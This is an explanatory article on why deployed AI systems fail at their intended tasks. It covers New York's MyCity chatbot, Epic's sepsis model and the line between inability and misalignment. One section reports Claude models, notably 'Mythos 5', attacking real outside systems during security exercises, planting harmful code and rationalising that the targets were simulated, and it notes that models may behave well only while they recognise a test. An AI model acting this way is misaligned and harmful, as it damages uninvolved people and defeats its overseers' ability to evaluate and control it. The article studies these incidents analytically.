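# Competence failures of deployed AI systems: why capable-seeming systems fail at their intended tasks

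## What counts as failing at the intended task

A competence failure occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) system fails at its intended task because it is unable to do it. The intended task is what the people who deploy the system want it to accomplish, which may differ from what the developers trained or tested it to do. In misalignment, by contrast, a system could do the task but does something else because its learned aims are not the ones its users or developers want. Hospitals, a house-buying company, taxi operators, lawyers, software teams and New York City's government have all deployed AI systems that looked good in tests or demonstrations but failed on the job. New York City's system, a chatbot, is unusually well documented because both reporters and auditors examined it closely.

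### The MyCity chatbot

In October 2023 New York City announced a chatbot, running on Microsoft's Azure AI services, for MyCity Business, its website for people who run or want to start a business. In *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use*, the New York City Mayor's Office (2023) promised owners "actionable and trusted information" from more than 2,000 web pages and articles, on topics that included how to comply with regulations and avoid violations and fines. The intended task, which few deployers state so plainly, was to help businesses follow the law.

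Five months later, reporters at The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that covers technology, tested it with questions an owner might ask. When asked whether buildings must accept tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, the bot said no. City law bars landlords from turning tenants away because of where their income comes from, unless the building is small and the landlord or the landlord's family lives in it. The bot also said, "Yes, you can make your restaurant cash-free," three or four years after the city council had passed a law requiring businesses to take cash. It said employers could take their workers' tips and funeral homes could conceal their prices. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, published in March 2024, also reported that the bot told Rosalind Black, a housing director at the nonprofit Legal Services NYC, that a landlord could lock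 a tenant out and charge any rent. The bot was inconsistent as well. It gave one reporter the right answer about vouchers but gave the wrong one to ten colleagues who asked the same question.

Mayor Eric Adams conceded that the answers from New York City's AI chatbot were "wrong in some areas" but kept it online, arguing that new technology improves when users find its faults. Offenhartz (2024) found in *New York City's AI chatbot*, an Associated Press report, that the bot was still giving false guidance that week. It said that an employer could fire a worker who complained of sexual harassment and that a restaurant could serve cheese a rat had bitten. The city strengthened its disclaimer, telling visitors not to use the responses as legal or professional advice. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), a reporter then asked the bot whether it was suitable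 for professional business advice, and it answered yes. The disclaimer gave the city some protection, but adding it meant giving up the intended task, because a compliance guide has no obvious use if nobody may rely on it.

The service lasted almost two more years, and in March 2025 the city expanded it to cover general questions about government services. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, was looking for savings and called the bot "functionally unusable". He put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that by 4 February the city had taken it down and posted a notice that the "beta test has ended". It has stayed down. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) describes the city still using its other AI tools and expanding some of them.

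### Claim, score, specification, task

The Office of Technology and Innovation, the agency that ran the bot, disputed that the bot had failed. In a reply that the New York City Comptroller, the city's elected auditor, published in December 2025, the office reported accuracy above 95% week after week, "nearly zero hallucinations" (fluent output that is false or has no basis in its source), and negative feedback on about 2.25% of responses.

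People who disagree about whether a system works are often judging it by different standards: the vendor's claim, the test score, the written specification or the intended task. A system can meet one of these standards and fail another.

When the first bad answers came out, a city spokesperson replied that the bot had already given thousands of people timely, accurate answers. That may well have been true, but the spokesperson didn't say how many answers were wrong. A busy service gives thousands of right answers even if it gets a large share wrong.

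The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the office had calculated the bot's accuracy by dividing by the prompts it had "recorded" rather than the questions people had asked. Dividing by the questions asked lowered accuracy for August 2025 to between 84.8% and 92.7%. The office had also left out responses that it classed as having "room for improvement". Its feedback figure had a similar flaw. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, but only 70 of them left a thumbs up or thumbs down, and 50 of those ratings were negative. The office divided the negative ratings by all questions, which gives about 2% and treats everyone who stayed silent as satisfied. The audit divided them by the 70 ratings, which gives 71% but probably overstates dissatisfaction, because annoyed people are likelier to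 click. Stronger evidence of failure comes from the office's own list of 48 questions that the bot should have handled, of which it left 23 unanswered.

Even if the 95% figure were correct, about 55 of the roughly 1,100 answers each month would be bad, and readers couldn't tell from the score whether those answers concerned parking or the dismissal of a pregnant employee.

A written specification states what a system must do in terms that somebody can check. If the city had specified that the same question must get the same answer, the bot would have failed, even with its 95% figure unchanged. When the auditors asked about business trash disposal, the bot refused to answer, but when they asked again it gave a detailed reply. They got nothing useful for "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" and a full answer after moving the word "kid" to the end. Even typing "nyc" instead of "NYC"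 changed the outcome. But the auditors concluded that the office had not established any specifications for MyCity. There was a citywide standard for website speed, and the two sides disagreed about whether the site met it. The auditors cited a chat feature that took more than 24 seconds to load against a limit of three, while the office replied that a slower class of transaction applied and that the site passed. Even if the office was right, a page that meets a speed standard can still advise a landlord to break the law.

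The bot failed at the task itself, giving false answers to elementary questions. The Markup could not establish whether any owner had acted on a false answer and suffered for it.

### From training to use

The way developers train AI systems helps explain how a system can score well and still fail at its task. Training starts with a program that has many adjustable values, often billions. The developer runs examples through it and repeatedly adjusts the values until the outputs fit the examples better. A language model, the kind of system behind most chatbots, learns in this way to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet. Further training then pushes it towards useful answers. The resulting system produces likely text. Whether that text is correct about a 2020 New York ordinance depends on what the training data contained, or on whether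 someone supplies the right document with the question. The city tried supplying documents, using its business web pages and later the articles behind 311, its public information line.

Developers then score the system on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, and usually report the share it gets right. After that, they deploy it to real users, who ask their own questions and act on the answers.

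Capability is what a system can do at its best or on average, and benchmark scores mostly measure that. Reliability is how consistently and predictably it performs across repeated runs and changed conditions, and how limited the harm is when it fails. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) take this idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people. They argue that it is independent of capability, so a very capable system can be less dependable than a modest one working within its limits. For example, two chatbots might each answer 90% of questions correctly. If one always fails on housing law and nothing else, its owner can send housing questions to a human, but if the other fails at random, its owner can do very little.

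The MyCity bot was closer to the second kind, partly because language models normally pick each fragment of text partly by chance from a range of likely ones. Two runs of the same question can therefore diverge early and end in opposite advice. Small differences in typing also matter because the model receives text as numbered fragments, and "NYC" and "nyc" can have different numbers. The office acknowledged that generative AI may respond inconsistently to the same question. The auditors suspected that frequent updates to the bot's underlying data also contributed.

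Systems can also fail because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. Test questions tend to be tidier than those of a parent with shaky English trying to place a five-year-old in a summer camp. The auditors worried that such users, along with people who have learning disabilities, would get the worst service. Distribution shift also affects systems other than chatbots. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) cites research on image-recognition models that developers had tested against artificially distorted pictures, but that were still not robust to ordinary changes in lighting or pose.

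### A taxonomy of AI that does not work

Distribution shift is one of several ways deployed AI fails. To catalogue them, Raji and her co-authors started with a public repository of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies that journalism professionals had helped compile. They kept a case if the technology was presented as AI, machine learning or data-driven and the reported harm came from a failure of the technology itself. That left 283 cases from 2012 to 2021. They divided these among themselves, tagged each with the element that had failed or the cause of the failure, met to merge and regroup the tags, and repeated the process until they had four families of failure. They then illustrated each kind with well-known cases, some from the academic literature.

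| Family | Kind of failure | Case given by Raji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible | Software meant to infer "criminality" from a face |
| | Practically impossible | Crime forecasting, which needs accurate crime records that do not exist |
| Engineering failures | Design | Voice matching that marked 97% of a set of English exams in Britain as suspicious |
| | Implementation | An Idaho formula for disability aid whose makers had to discard two-thirds of their records |
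| | Missing safety features | A smoke detector that an accidental wave of the hand could switch off |
| Post-deployment failures | Robustness | A Google search result that presented what not to do during a seizure as the thing to do |
| | Adversarial attack | 3D-printed masks that fool face detection |
| | Unanticipated interactions | Las Vegas police who used unsuitable photos in almost half of a year's face searches |
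| Communication failures | Falsified or overstated capabilities | ScaleFactor, a start-up whose "AI" bookkeeping was mostly the work of accountants |
| | Misrepresented capabilities | Amazon, which promoted face recognition to police at a lower confidence threshold than it later said they should use |

The exam case shows how much harm a single design choice can do. After a television programme exposed cheating on English tests by international students, the test company used voice recognition to look for stand-ins. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable, and the British Home Office, which lacked the expertise to check the results, began to cancel visas. Experts' later estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. Raji and colleagues could not tell whether the developers had tuned the model to catch more cheats even if that meant flagging more innocent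 people, but nobody had designed the process to protect those who were wrongly accused.

A collection of press reports cannot show how often AI fails or which family of failures is the largest, because journalists cover failures that are dramatic and that come to light. The families also overlap. IBM's Watson, sold to hospitals as an aid to cancer treatment, appears in the paper as both a practically impossible task and a misrepresented product. MyCity would also go in more than one row, because it was tested too little, handled ordinary phrasing poorly, and came with a promise of "trusted information" that it could not keep.

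"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" lists failures instead of defining success because it finds a problem with each of three definitions of functionality. The first is the dictionary's, fitness for the intended use, but some intended uses are impossible. The second is living up to the vendor's performance claims, but a vendor can choose specifications that leave the buyer's problem unsolved. The third is meeting the expectations of everyone with a stake in the system, which is too broad because it includes every ethical objection as well as the question of whether the system works. The first definition holds up better than the paper allows if the aim is only to recognise failure, because a system deployed on an impossible task fails at it every time and, under that definition, counts as failing.

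### The assumption that AI works

Beyond criticizing bad products, Raji and colleagues argued that scholars and policymakers, including critics of AI, mostly take for granted that the systems work. Ethics guidelines discuss how to make the public trust AI but seldom whether it deserves trust; in one review of such guidelines, only one document proposed ensuring that AI meets public expectations. Audits of hiring software check whether it selects enough people from protected groups but rarely whether its predictions mean anything. They noted exceptions, including American guidelines for medical software and the European Union's draft AI Act. They also argued that assuming AI works keeps people from using consumer protection and product liability laws, which already cover goods that do not work.

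They extended the charge to fears that people might lose control of very intelligent machines. They called these fears "extremely premature" because a system must work before it can become too capable to control. They made that judgement in June 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT. At the end of 2026, the strongest models often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Limited capability is therefore no longer a good reason to dismiss the fear.

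The complaint about deployed products has held up better. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and reported in February 2026 that two years of rising capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. They cite the New York chatbot as one example of a system that looked capable in internal assessments and then failed in use.

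## How inability differs from misalignment

New York's chatbot gave landlords bad advice, presumably because it could do no better. A more capable system may fail in the same visible way even though it could do the task. In *What is the alignment problem?*, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, defined a system as having the capability if it could do the intended task, and as aligned if it does that task as well as it could. A system that doesn't do the task therefore lacks capability, alignment or both.

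Misalignment in this sense can occur without hostility or anything like a plan. Leike's everyday examples include an advertisement that plays before a music video and a computer that restarts without saving a file, even though it could have done so.

To show that a system is misaligned, someone has to prove that it could have done the task, which is very hard when the system doesn't do it. Leike gives the example of a customer service representative who doesn't answer a question. The representative may not know the answer, or the employer may have forbidden giving it, and the caller can't tell which. A verdict of inability is therefore always provisional, because it means only that nobody has found the ability yet.

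In 2018, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a narrower definition, under which an AI system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He later settled on the name "intent alignment" for this. He compared such a system to a human assistant who is doing their best but may misread an instruction or be wrong about the world. Learning more would make them a better assistant but not a more aligned one.

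The two definitions classify careless mistakes differently. Suppose an assistant who can read a calendar books a flight for the wrong day. The assistant was trying to help, so they are aligned by Christiano's definition, but they did the task less well than they could, which is an alignment failure by Leike's. The MyCity bot's inconsistent answers about rent vouchers are hard to classify for the same reason. The bot could answer correctly in the sense that it sometimes did, but the city needed answers that were right no matter who asked. Nothing suggests that the bot could provide those, so inability is the better label.

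The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines alignment more broadly. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) describes it as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", including whether it respects the limits it has been given. Taken literally, this definition would make every unreliable system misaligned, including the MyCity bot.

### Whether motive and competence come apart

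Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who commented on Christiano's post, took the definition to cover the first of two tasks. Developers would first build a system that is trying to do what people want, and then make it competent enough to succeed. The two tasks are separable, since a person can sincerely try to help and still fail. Shah also thought they carried different risks, because a well-motivated system would certainly make mistakes but seemed much less likely to cause something like human extinction.

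A critic in the same discussion argued that there is no real line between inability and misalignment. Inverse reinforcement learning systems infer what a person wants from how the person behaves. If such a system makes poor assumptions about human behaviour, it will infer the wrong wishes and pursue them skilfully. One observer can say the system is trying to do what the person wants but is mistaken about what that is, while another can say it is pursuing something the person doesn't want, so whether it counts as misaligned depends partly on the observer's interpretation. The critic added that a well-meaning system can still make enormous mistakes, for example by becoming convinced that it is inside a simulation and acting disastrously as a result.

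The respondent conceded that this could happen but saw no argument that it was likely, let alone more likely than a system with the wrong goal. As a rough criterion, the respondent suggested that if a system can predict that its user would forbid an irreversible act, and does it anyway, it is hard to maintain that the system is trying to help. Another participant worried that the distinction would lead people to label urgent problems, such as helping people understand their own values, as "competence" problems and treat them as less urgent. Christiano agreed that a definition shouldn't set priorities, but kept the distinction because the problems differ and probably need different techniques.

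The critic is right that the line between inability and misalignment isn't sharp. This matters less in engineering than in philosophy, because an engineer can find out which change would repair a system without settling what the system "really" wants. The question hardly comes up for simple systems. Christiano and Shah both accepted that talk of motives loses its meaning at low levels of capability. A program that reads handwritten digits isn't trying to do anything, so inability is the only sensible diagnosis when it mistakes a 4 for a 9.

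### Tests that separate the two

The most direct test is to try to bring out the missing ability with better prompting or a little extra training. If a few examples are enough, the ability was probably there already, because so little training could hardly have created it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) did something like this with Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote computer code. They gave it programming problems preceded by examples of code, some sound and some with subtle bugs. Codex wrote worse programs after the buggy examples, even when the prompt also told it to write correct code, so it was evidently able to write better ones. It had been trained to continue a text in the same style, and buggy code tends to come with more buggy code.

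A failed attempt to bring out an ability is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the examiners may have picked the wrong prompt. Success after heavy retraining is also little evidence that the model already had the ability, because retraining can create it. A single bad answer can involve both inability and misalignment. No prompt will make a language model recall a court case it never learned, but the model may be able to write "I don't know", and training that rewards guessing can make it less likely to do so. Leike listed "don't make stuff up" among the unstated intentions that language models violate.

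Examiners can also give the system the fact it seems to lack. If the customer service representative is handed the answer and reads it out, they had stayed silent because they didn't know it. If they still say nothing, the employer's instructions are the likelier cause. Researchers can easily repeat this test with an AI model by inserting the fact into the record of a failed run, restarting the model from that point and counting what it does over many attempts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used this method in *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026) to study a security exercise in which Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went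 ahead much less often.

That result suggests that the model held a mistaken belief, but it doesn't excuse the model, which almost never checked its assumption. The method also has a weakness, because an inserted fact can hint at what the examiner wants. A change in behaviour may therefore show obedience more than understanding.

The pattern of errors is another clue to whether a system is incapable or misaligned. A shop assistant who can't add will overcharge some customers and undercharge others. If every mistake favours the shop, a customer may reasonably suspect something other than bad arithmetic. But inability can also produce consistent errors in one direction, as a slow clock does, so one-sided errors are only a reason to investigate.

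### Scatter and lean in "The Hot Mess of AI"

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this clue into a measurement. They borrowed a formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the target and the average of a system's answers over many runs. Variance is the spread of the answers around that average. The researchers defined error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 when a system fails in the same way every time and 1 when its errors have no consistent direction.

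In their coding experiments, each run produces a list with a one for every check the finished program passes and a zero for every check it fails. The error is the average squared distance from a list of all ones. If an agent passes a certain check in a share *p* of its runs, its error on that check is 1 − *p*. This is the sum of the squared bias, (1 − *p*)², and the variance, *p*(1 − *p*). Incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals *p*. A check that the agent passes nine times in ten therefore has an incoherence of 0.9, and one that it always fails has an incoherence of 0. Over many checks, incoherence is the chance that a randomly chosen failed check would pass on a rerun.

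The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI risk. They usually ran each question at least 30 times. For multiple-choice questions, they used a related formula based on probabilities.

In every setting, errors became more scattered as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When asked about disconnection, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every run. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate but clearly more incoherent. However, allowing more reasoning slightly reduced the scatter in most models. The scatter seems to depend more on how long a model happens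 to reason on a particular attempt than on how much reasoning it is allowed.

Size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a toy experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias shrank faster than variance, meaning that they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently. From these results, Hägele and colleagues predict that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will tend to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

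Bias and variance don't correspond to misalignment and inability, though measuring them is useful. A model that has learned a false date gives the same wrong answer every time, which counts as pure bias even though no wrong aim is involved. A model that sabotaged its work in one run out of ten and passed in the other nine would have an incoherence of 0.9, even though each act of sabotage served an aim. The ratio can also rise while a system improves. If an agent goes from never passing a check to passing it half the time, its incoherence on that check rises from 0 to 0.5.

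The choice of tasks also matters, because bias is only defined where there is a known right answer, and the researchers believe that none of their tasks meaningfully rewarded the wrong thing. They split bias into two parts: the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what people intended. Greater capability should shrink the first gap and the variance, but it does not shrink the second gap, which they worry would come to dominate wherever developers have specified the objective badly. The prediction of accidents therefore applies best to systems that developers trained towards the right target, and people often disagree about whether they did.

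### An agent that keeps its skill and loses the goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives a clear example of a system with the wrong target. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward, to teach a system to play a simple video game called CoinRun. The game's character starts at the left of the screen, jumps over obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. The researchers then moved it somewhere else.

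The agent still ran and jumped skilfully, but it headed for the end of the level and often passed the coin on the way. Getting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same rewards in training, so training had not favoured the intended goal. The researchers called this goal misgeneralization. In another of their games, agents earned rewards for opening chests with keys, which were scarce during training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agents kept gathering keys they had no use for.

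Distribution shift causes both this kind of failure and ordinary loss of skill. An agent that loses its skill in the new setting falls into pits, while the CoinRun agent jumped over the pits but went to the wrong place. When the researchers placed the coin in a random position in a few per cent of the training levels, the failure became much rarer, which suggests that the agent already had nearly everything it needed.

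One can still argue that the agent failed through inability, because it never had a chance to learn that the coin mattered. The critic of intent alignment would add that "goal" is only a label observers put on its behaviour. The label is still useful because it lets observers predict that more practice at jumping would carry the agent past the coin more safely.

### Security tests that reached real systems

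Events in 2026 raised the same question about far more capable systems. Anthropic's September assessment covered four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The instructions had described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open. In July the company had called the incidents closer to operational failures. It reasoned that the models had believed the real targets were part of the exercise, since their written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. If so, the models had made an honest mistake based on false information, which would not count as misalignment under Christiano's definition.

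By September, Anthropic had acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said. In the incident that troubled it most, Claude Mythos 5 had put a malicious package into a public software repository. Researchers restarted the model from points within the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that its surroundings were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

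The researchers also showed fresh copies of the same model individual results from the incident, without the rest of the task. The copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. The model was therefore able to interpret the evidence, but interpreted it worse when the correct reading would have ended the task. Anthropic found biased reasoning and recklessness, and judged the conduct misaligned. It rated the other models as less worrying. An internal research model had stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

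AISI had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in July, during a test for which AISI had deliberately enabled internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get harmful code into the software project of someone unconnected to the test.

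Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run for AISI with simulated tools, so that nothing could reach the real internet. Mythos 5 was working from a summary of its progress, as models do on long tasks. The researchers inserted up to 16 clarifications into the summary, for example that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels. With about four clarifications, the model usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and fall outside the exercise. Yet with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only three runs of 25.

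In this replay, an order usually stopped the model where facts had not, which is difficult to explain as missing knowledge. The researchers also listed 15 kinds of plainly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. One treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was artificial, though many human programmers keep such files. Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a general weakness at reasoning doesn't account for them.

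The failure is better described as misalignment, though of an unusual kind. Anthropic found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the exercise they were given. Järviniemi and colleagues think the bias probably came from a drive to complete assigned tasks, though they admit this is hard to establish. The intended task included leaving strangers alone, but the models pursued a version without that limit. The critic of intent alignment had imagined a helpful system misled by a false belief that it was in a simulation. In this case, the drive to finish the task seems to have at least partly caused the false belief, so the mistake and the motive were not separate causes.

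Some doubt remains because the replays really were simulations. A model that called them simulated was correct, which makes it harder to infer from its behaviour how it would act in the real world. Much of the evidence also comes from the models' written reasoning, which doesn't always reflect what produced an action.

### What more capability repairs

When a system fails because it lacks the ability to do a task, it needs better data, the missing document, more training or a stronger model. If none of these works, someone else should do the job. Training a chatbot to be more eager to help will not teach it New York's housing law.

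An easier remedy for scattered errors is to run the system several times and combine the answers. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias did not change. This works better for questions than for actions, because averaging cannot undo an action such as a coding agent's deletion of a live database.

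When a system is misaligned, more capability can make matters worse. In the Codex experiments, the model wrote worse programs after buggy examples than after sound ones, and the gap grew with model size. Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar trend when they put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider. The rate rose from 8% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 60% for the more capable Mythos 5. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. These comparisons are rough because Opus 4.8 often ran out of working memory before it could finish, and GPT-6 Astra, in its reasoning, usually described the results it was getting as fabricated.

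The models' stated reasons for holding back help explain the rise. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't complete an attack, they mostly cited practical obstacles, such as trouble opening an account, and seldom the harm. Inability is the safeguard in such a model, and it weakens as the model becomes more skilled.

More capable models don't necessarily misbehave more. Claude models released after Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code in 1% of runs or fewer. Anthropic found that adding alignment exercises to the later stages of training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, and it thinks this may explain some of the improvement. The exercises target the tendency to misbehave, which greater skill alone would not have changed.

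AISI's researchers do not yet attribute the fall to better alignment. Mythos 5 suggested in only 2% of runs that the exercises might be testing its alignment, while later Claude models did so much more often. A model that recognises such a test may behave well only while it lasts, in which case the fault remains and the model's greater capability has made it harder to find.

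## A sepsis alarm in hundreds of American hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model is a statistical formula that uses a hospital patient's records to estimate the risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection so severe that it damages the body's own organs. Epic Systems, a Wisconsin company whose software holds the records of about half of American patients, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals used it.

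Sepsis kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids, and they need to start early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which each hour of delay was associated with a 4% rise in mortality. But the common signs, such as fever, a fast heartbeat or a low white blood cell count, can resemble those of other conditions, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Tom Valley, an intensive care doctor at the university, describes how hard it can be to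 tell which patients with an infection can go home with antibiotics and which might need intensive care. The model was meant to warn staff before they had recognised the sepsis, since even a correct warning is of little use once treatment has begun.

### How the first version turned a record into a score

Epic developed version 1 from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The method, penalized logistic regression, is old and fairly simple. Each item that the formula uses, such as the patient's age, a laboratory result or an order for a drug, becomes a number *x*, which the formula multiplies by a fixed weight *w*. It then adds up the products and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

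z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A large positive total gives a risk near 1 and a large negative total gives a risk near 0. The developer adjusts the weights until past patients who had sepsis get high risks and the others get low ones. "Penalized" means that the fitting procedure also discourages large weights, so that the formula relies less on coincidences in the training records.

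Epic's software puts the result on a scale from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 or 20 minutes. If the score reaches a threshold the hospital chose, staff get an alert. Epic recommended a threshold between five and eight, and a committee at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, chose six.

### Four measures of an alarm

Once a hospital has set a threshold, three percentages describe how well the alarm works. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the alarm flags. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity, because more patients cross it, both with and without sepsis.

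The fourth measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), summarizes how well a model ranks patients across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Because it compares one patient of each kind, it does not reflect how rare sepsis is in a real hospital, where patients without it may outnumber those with it by 20 or 30 to one.

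### What Michigan found in 2021

Epic's information sheet listed an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, of which 2,552 involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the threshold of six, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations (18%). It caught 843 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%, and 12% of the hospitalizations it flagged involved sepsis.

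Staff had often acted before they needed the alert. Of the 843 patients the model flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, meaning before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it. Of the 1,709 patients the model missed, 60% got timely antibiotics anyway, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. That leaves about 870 patients whom an earlier warning might have helped, and the model flagged roughly a fifth of them.

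Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, traced the gap between the two AUROC figures to choices Epic made during development. He explains in Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply differently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic therefore trained the model to find the cases clinicians recognised, when they recognised them, although "we know that clinicians miss sepsis". Singh thought Epic and Michigan had measured different things, not that Epic had miscalculated. Michigan's definition was closer to the ones federal agencies use.

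Epic replied, in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. That is true, but the researchers' threshold of six was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have missed more than the 67% of sepsis cases missed at six. Changing the threshold also can't improve the model's AUROC of 0.63. Epic's better argument was that the model would probably have found 183 patients who might otherwise have gone unnoticed, but the hospital would have had to respond to about 38 flagged patients to find each one.

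Results at other hospitals varied, but the average was close to Michigan's. Researchers at Northwell Health pooled outside tests of the sepsis model and found an AUROC of 0.65, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic responded that most of the studies covered its first-generation models. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston, where version 1 was running in 2023. Within a six-hour window, the model's sensitivity was 14.7%, and its alerts were right 7.6% of the time. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun, and the median lead time was zero minutes.

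### An alarm that echoes the doctor

Alerts may come so late because version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so the orders would often have accompanied the disease in the training records, and the model could have been fitted to give them substantial weight. Such a model looks accurate when tested on old records, because patients with an order score high and many of them do turn out to have sepsis. On the ward, the order raises the score only after a doctor suspects sepsis, so the software alerts the doctor to something they already suspected. Researchers call this label leakage, because the model's inputs contain information about the answer.

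Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested whether version 1 could predict sepsis before doctors acted. They evaluated the model several times on 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, discarding more of its later predictions each time. In the strictest test, they kept only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture (which looks for bacteria in the blood) or a lactate test (which can show that organs are short of oxygen). Any of these orders suggests somebody already suspects sepsis.

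| Scores that count | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

At 0.47, the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance. Researchers usually test such models on scores from before the patient meets the criteria, but in 85% of the sepsis cases clinicians had placed at least one of those orders by then. The usual test therefore gives a model credit for many cases that staff are already treating.

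Leakage may not explain the whole drop. Records contain less information early in a stay, with a median of 22 orders at the first sign of treatment and 79 when patients met the criteria. To account for this, the researchers built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. More than half of the drop in Epic's model may therefore reflect how hard it is to predict sepsis from early data, and leakage is a likely cause of the rest.

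During version 1's training, an easy signal coincided with the intended one, as it had for the game-playing agent that ran past the coin. But version 1 also lacked the skill its task required. At Michigan, it showed no ability to identify patients with sepsis before their doctors did, at any threshold, so this was a competence failure.

### The second version

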